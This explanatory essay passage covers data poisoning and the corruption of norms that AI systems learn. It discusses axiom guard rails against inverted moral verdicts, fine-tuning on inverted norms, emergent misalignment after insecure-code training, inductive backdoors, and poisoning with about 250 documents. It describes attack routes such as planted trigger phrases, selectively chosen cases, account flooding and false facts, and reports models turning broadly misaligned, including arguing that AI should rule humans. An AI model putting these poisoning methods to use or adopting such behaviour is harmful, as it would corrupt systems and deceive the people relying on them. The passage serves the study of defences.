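Two other features limit a single speaker's influence. Every report must leave some weight on "no idea", so nobody can settle a question alone, and counting the same statement twice changes nothing. A person could still flood the system with many separate statements, so the paper suggests counting only each speaker's latest one.

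Even with perfect weights, this method only identifies what a community believes. If everyone on the island sincerely approves of kicking dogs, the learner will correctly infer that they approve. The paper therefore warns against letting such beliefs guide an AI system's actions without separate moral guard rails.

### An inverted world

Olson and Forbus tested guard rails of this kind in 2023, using a method from research on moral development. Psychologists ask people whether a transgression would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. People tend to say yes for breaches of convention, such as a boy entering the girls' bathroom, but not for moral wrongs, such as hitting a brother.

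The researchers collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from such studies, 40 of them moral and 93 conventional. They inverted every verdict, so the training data labeled hitting people, talking back to teachers and eating with one's fingers as obligatory. One version of their program learned only from these inverted verdicts. The other also had five fixed axioms: it is forbidden to harm an agent, restrict someone's freedom, act unfairly or block access to resources, and it is obligatory to help others.

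The second version judges whether kicking a dog is wrong by constructing a hypothetical instance and searching for a chain of facts that connects it to an axiom. It finds that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it, so kicking a dog is forbidden. A verdict derived from an axiom overrides testimony, however many people disagree. If the program finds no chain, it uses the testimony.

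The researchers tested both versions on the 109 descriptions that remained after removing duplicates.

| Test cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases that depend on a prohibition (27) | 0 | 27 |
| Moral cases that depend on an obligation (7) | 0 | 1 |
| Conventions, judged by the inverted world's rules (75) | 75 | 74 |

With axioms, the program got 28 of the 34 moral cases right and still learned nearly all the inverted conventions. It rejected the one about talking back to teachers because it linked talking back to harm. In two of the 28 cases, it reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm, while the researchers had labeled it a restriction of freedom.

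Both versions answered every question about permissibility correctly when Olson and Forbus trained them on the original verdicts, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which version an attacker could corrupt.

The score of 0 without axioms is expected, because a learner that accepts whatever it is told must fail when everyone tells it the opposite of the truth. The score of 27 out of 27 with axioms is more informative, but it took a lot of human help. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a transgression was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand.

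In his 2025 dissertation, Olson reports the same scores with seven axioms, including bans on lying and breaking agreements. He also describes adding 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's background knowledge. The program uses one of these rules to infer that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. The experiment is good evidence that fixed prohibitions can withstand any number of false verdicts once a program has the facts it needs to apply them, but much weaker evidence about acts for which nobody has prepared those facts.

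### Why the duty to help gave way

The axioms protected only one of the seven cases that depended on an obligation, because an obligation, unlike a prohibition, does not extend to more specific acts. A ban on harming rules out kicking, but a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help this particular injured stranger, since helping someone else could also fulfil it. When the program received the inverted testimony against helping the injured, it found no conflict with its axiom and adopted the new norm.

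Olson and Forbus compare this with Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which state exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgment about when and how to act. An attacker could therefore still teach their program to ignore people in need, though he couldn't teach it to hit them.

A developer could try to repair this in two ways. The first is to write more specific duties, such as Olson's example, "help someone who is unconscious." But each duty protects only the situations it describes, so the developer would again have to list cases in advance. The second is to have the program work out what happens if nobody helps. Leaving an unconscious person in the street may lead to harm, in which case the ban on harming would cover the omission. The program would then need to decide which omissions count as causing harm, or it might condemn anyone who ever failed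 to help.

### Who picks the axioms, and what counts as harm

Olson defends axioms with a story from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes everything his friends tell him, so he believes them when they joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if the moon were made of cheese, Joe would not know it, because he would believe his friends either way. A program that learns norms only from testimony has the same problem. If internet trolls had trained it, it would have learned the opposite norms with the same confidence. The argument assumes that some norms are true whatever anyone believes, which many philosophers deny.

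Olson raises the objection that axioms are also testimony, from the people who wrote them. He replies that a few abstract axioms depend less on one society's outlook than a large set of verdicts does. He also wants the people who write the axioms to reason as if they did not know their own place in society, an idea he takes from John Rawls. He admits that this may not fully answer the objection.

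People can read and debate a short list of five axioms much more easily than a million cases. But a mistake in an axiom does more damage than a mistake in one case. An attacker who could rewrite the ban on causing harm would change every verdict that depends on it.

Deciding which acts count as harm may be harder than agreeing on the axioms. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure him. Under the program's rules, a duty to operate implies a duty to cause harm, which contradicts the ban on harm. Olson and Forbus think such contradictions are useful because they reveal moral dilemmas. Olson later suggests that axioms might supply reasons for and against an act, while a person makes the final judgment.

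People may also disagree about the facts. According to research that Olson and Forbus cite, some Brahmans believe that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their system to treat this as a convention at most. That may be the right answer, but it doesn't follow from the axiom against harm alone, because someone has to decide whether there is a soul to harm.

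An attacker could also exploit this dependence on facts. If he got the program to classify dogs as non-agents, the ban on harming would no longer cover kicking them, and the program would go back to accepting testimony. Olson argues that an artificial agent can use its own sensors to check factual claims but not norms. Sensors would help with some claims about dogs, but not with claims about souls. The inverted-world experiment changed only the verdicts, so it did not test the effect of false facts.

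More recent work by the same group gives each user their own guard rails. In a May 2026 preprint, Olson and colleagues describe SocialBot, a program that answers questions about what its users like. It stores each user's instructions separately and, before sharing anything about a user, checks only that user's instructions. If the user has not given permission, SocialBot treats sharing as forbidden, so a stranger cannot get the information by insisting that sharing is fine.

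In one test, a user called Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot replies that it can't say. Neither instruction is a special case of the other, and in such conflicts the ban prevails where the two overlap, whichever came first. Olson and colleagues report correct answers in all 1,536 of their synthetic dialogues. However, the dialogues covered only one kind of action and tested conflicting instructions, not deception. Someone posing as Plato could still give SocialBot permission in his name.

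### Reversing the norms in Moral Stories

A language model has no separate list of axioms to protect it from learning inverted verdicts, and *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* (Kiehne, Kroll and Balke, 2022) provides some evidence that pretraining on a great deal of ordinary moral opinion doesn't protect it either. The paper studies whether models can adapt to groups that reject majority norms, but its method also works as a test of inverted verdicts.

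Researchers took the norms in Moral Stories and generated opposites, so that "Fat shaming is mean" became "It's good to fat shame", and swapped the labels on the matching actions. In a third version, the norm made the behaviour optional, so both actions counted as moral. They fine-tuned seven models, with between 66 million and 2.7 billion parameters, to read a norm and an action and decide whether the action was moral by that norm. The table shows the results for ALBERT, the most accurate model. Guessing would score 50%.

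| Fine-tuned on | Original norms | Inverted norms |
|---|---|---|
| Original norms | 94.2% | 45.5% |
| Inverted norms | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| All three versions together | 90.8% | 88.1% |

ALBERT learned the inverted norms almost as well as the originals, so its pretraining did little to prevent this. The 27.8% is worse than it looks because every test question stated the norm, and the model only had to compare the action with it. After training on inverted norms, the model evidently kept applying the verdicts it had learned, even when they contradicted the stated norm.

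Training on all three versions largely prevented this. The mixture contained contrast pairs, in which the same action received opposite verdicts under opposite norms, so the model could not predict the label from the action alone and had to use the norm. Pretraining mattered, since models that started from random weights learned nothing useful from the mixture.

Kiehne and colleagues used synthetic norms and models that are tiny by current standards. The mixture also only stops a model from relying on memorised verdicts. A model that applies whatever norm it reads will apply a bad one too, so an attacker will target the person who writes the norms instead.

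### Narrow examples and broad changes

ALBERT's training changed its verdicts on the subjects the training covered. In larger models, training on a narrow subject can also change unrelated behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in ordinary conversation, for example by giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should rule over humans. It did so in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

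The code examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the person you are working for". The model seems to have partly learned the broad one. A second set of examples supports this reading. The assistant's code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on these examples did not produce the broad misbehaviour.

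In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly even when no individual example is harmful. Fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds led it to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they trained a model on innocuous personal details, such as a taste in music, that together fit Adolf Hitler but did not individually identify him. The model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

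Checking the examples one by one would fail because details that barely identify someone separately can single them out together. A detail might be true of one person in ten, but ten independent details like that would all be true of only one person in ten billion. In this language-model case, as with true verdicts selected to mislead, the harm comes from which examples are selected.

An attacker may also need only a few hundred examples. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They added malicious documents to the general text they used to train language models, so that a particular phrase would make the models produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tested, from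 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The odds formula suggests why clean text gives so little protection. If the phrase occurs only in the planted documents, adding more clean text leaves the number of honest cases showing how a model should respond to it at zero. However, producing gibberish is much simpler than following a corrupted norm, and the experiment does not establish that the same number of documents would work for more complex behaviour or for the largest current models.

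### What each defence can stop

None of these studies compares the possible defences directly, but the examples show where each would help.

| Defence | Against false verdicts | Against true cases selected to mislead | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed axioms | Strong for prohibitions, weak for obligations | Can block a forbidden conclusion however the learner reached it | Sound axioms and true background facts |
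| Provenance checks | Reduce the weight of doubtful sources | Help only if someone doubts the source's choice of cases | Reliable records of who supplied each case |
| Limits on each source | Stop one person from outvoting the rest | Limit how far one person's selection can skew the whole | Telling real people from duplicate accounts |
| Reasons in training | Can expose a verdict that doesn't fit its reason | Can show the learner which lesson the cases support | True reasons that the learner actually uses |

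Provenance checks, which establish where a case came from, can greatly increase the number of lies needed to mislead a learner. In the example with the dogs, suppose the learner had given each lie a weight of 0.3 because it couldn't verify the source. After two lies, its belief in "forbidden" would be 0.82 instead of 0.08, and it would take 13 lies to make it accept "obligatory". But a trusted source can be wrong, or pass on cases that somebody else selected.

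Limits on each source guard against flooding. If every report has a weight of 0.9, an attacker who makes twelve reports outweighs ten honest people who make one each. If only each person's latest report counts, the attacker has one report against ten and loses. He could get around this limit by opening twelve accounts, so it works only if the system can also identify who is speaking. The form of the limit also matters. A rule that no source may supply more than 1% of a training set would not have stopped the 250 poisoned documents, which were a far smaller share of the text.

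The computer security class is the best evidence here for stating reasons, because a legitimate purpose changed what the model learned from the same code. This fits Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, in which documents about different values led models to generalise differently from the same conversations. But an attacker could also attach a plausible but false reason to each misleading case, and a learner that pays attention to reasons might then go wrong faster than one that ignores them.

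Developers could also focus on protecting the few cases where the norm and the rival rule give different verdicts, because an attacker does the most damage by changing or removing those. If there are five such cases in a hundred, a developer who can't check all hundred may still be able to check those five and write more, provided that somebody has worked out which rival rule the attacker wants the system to learn.
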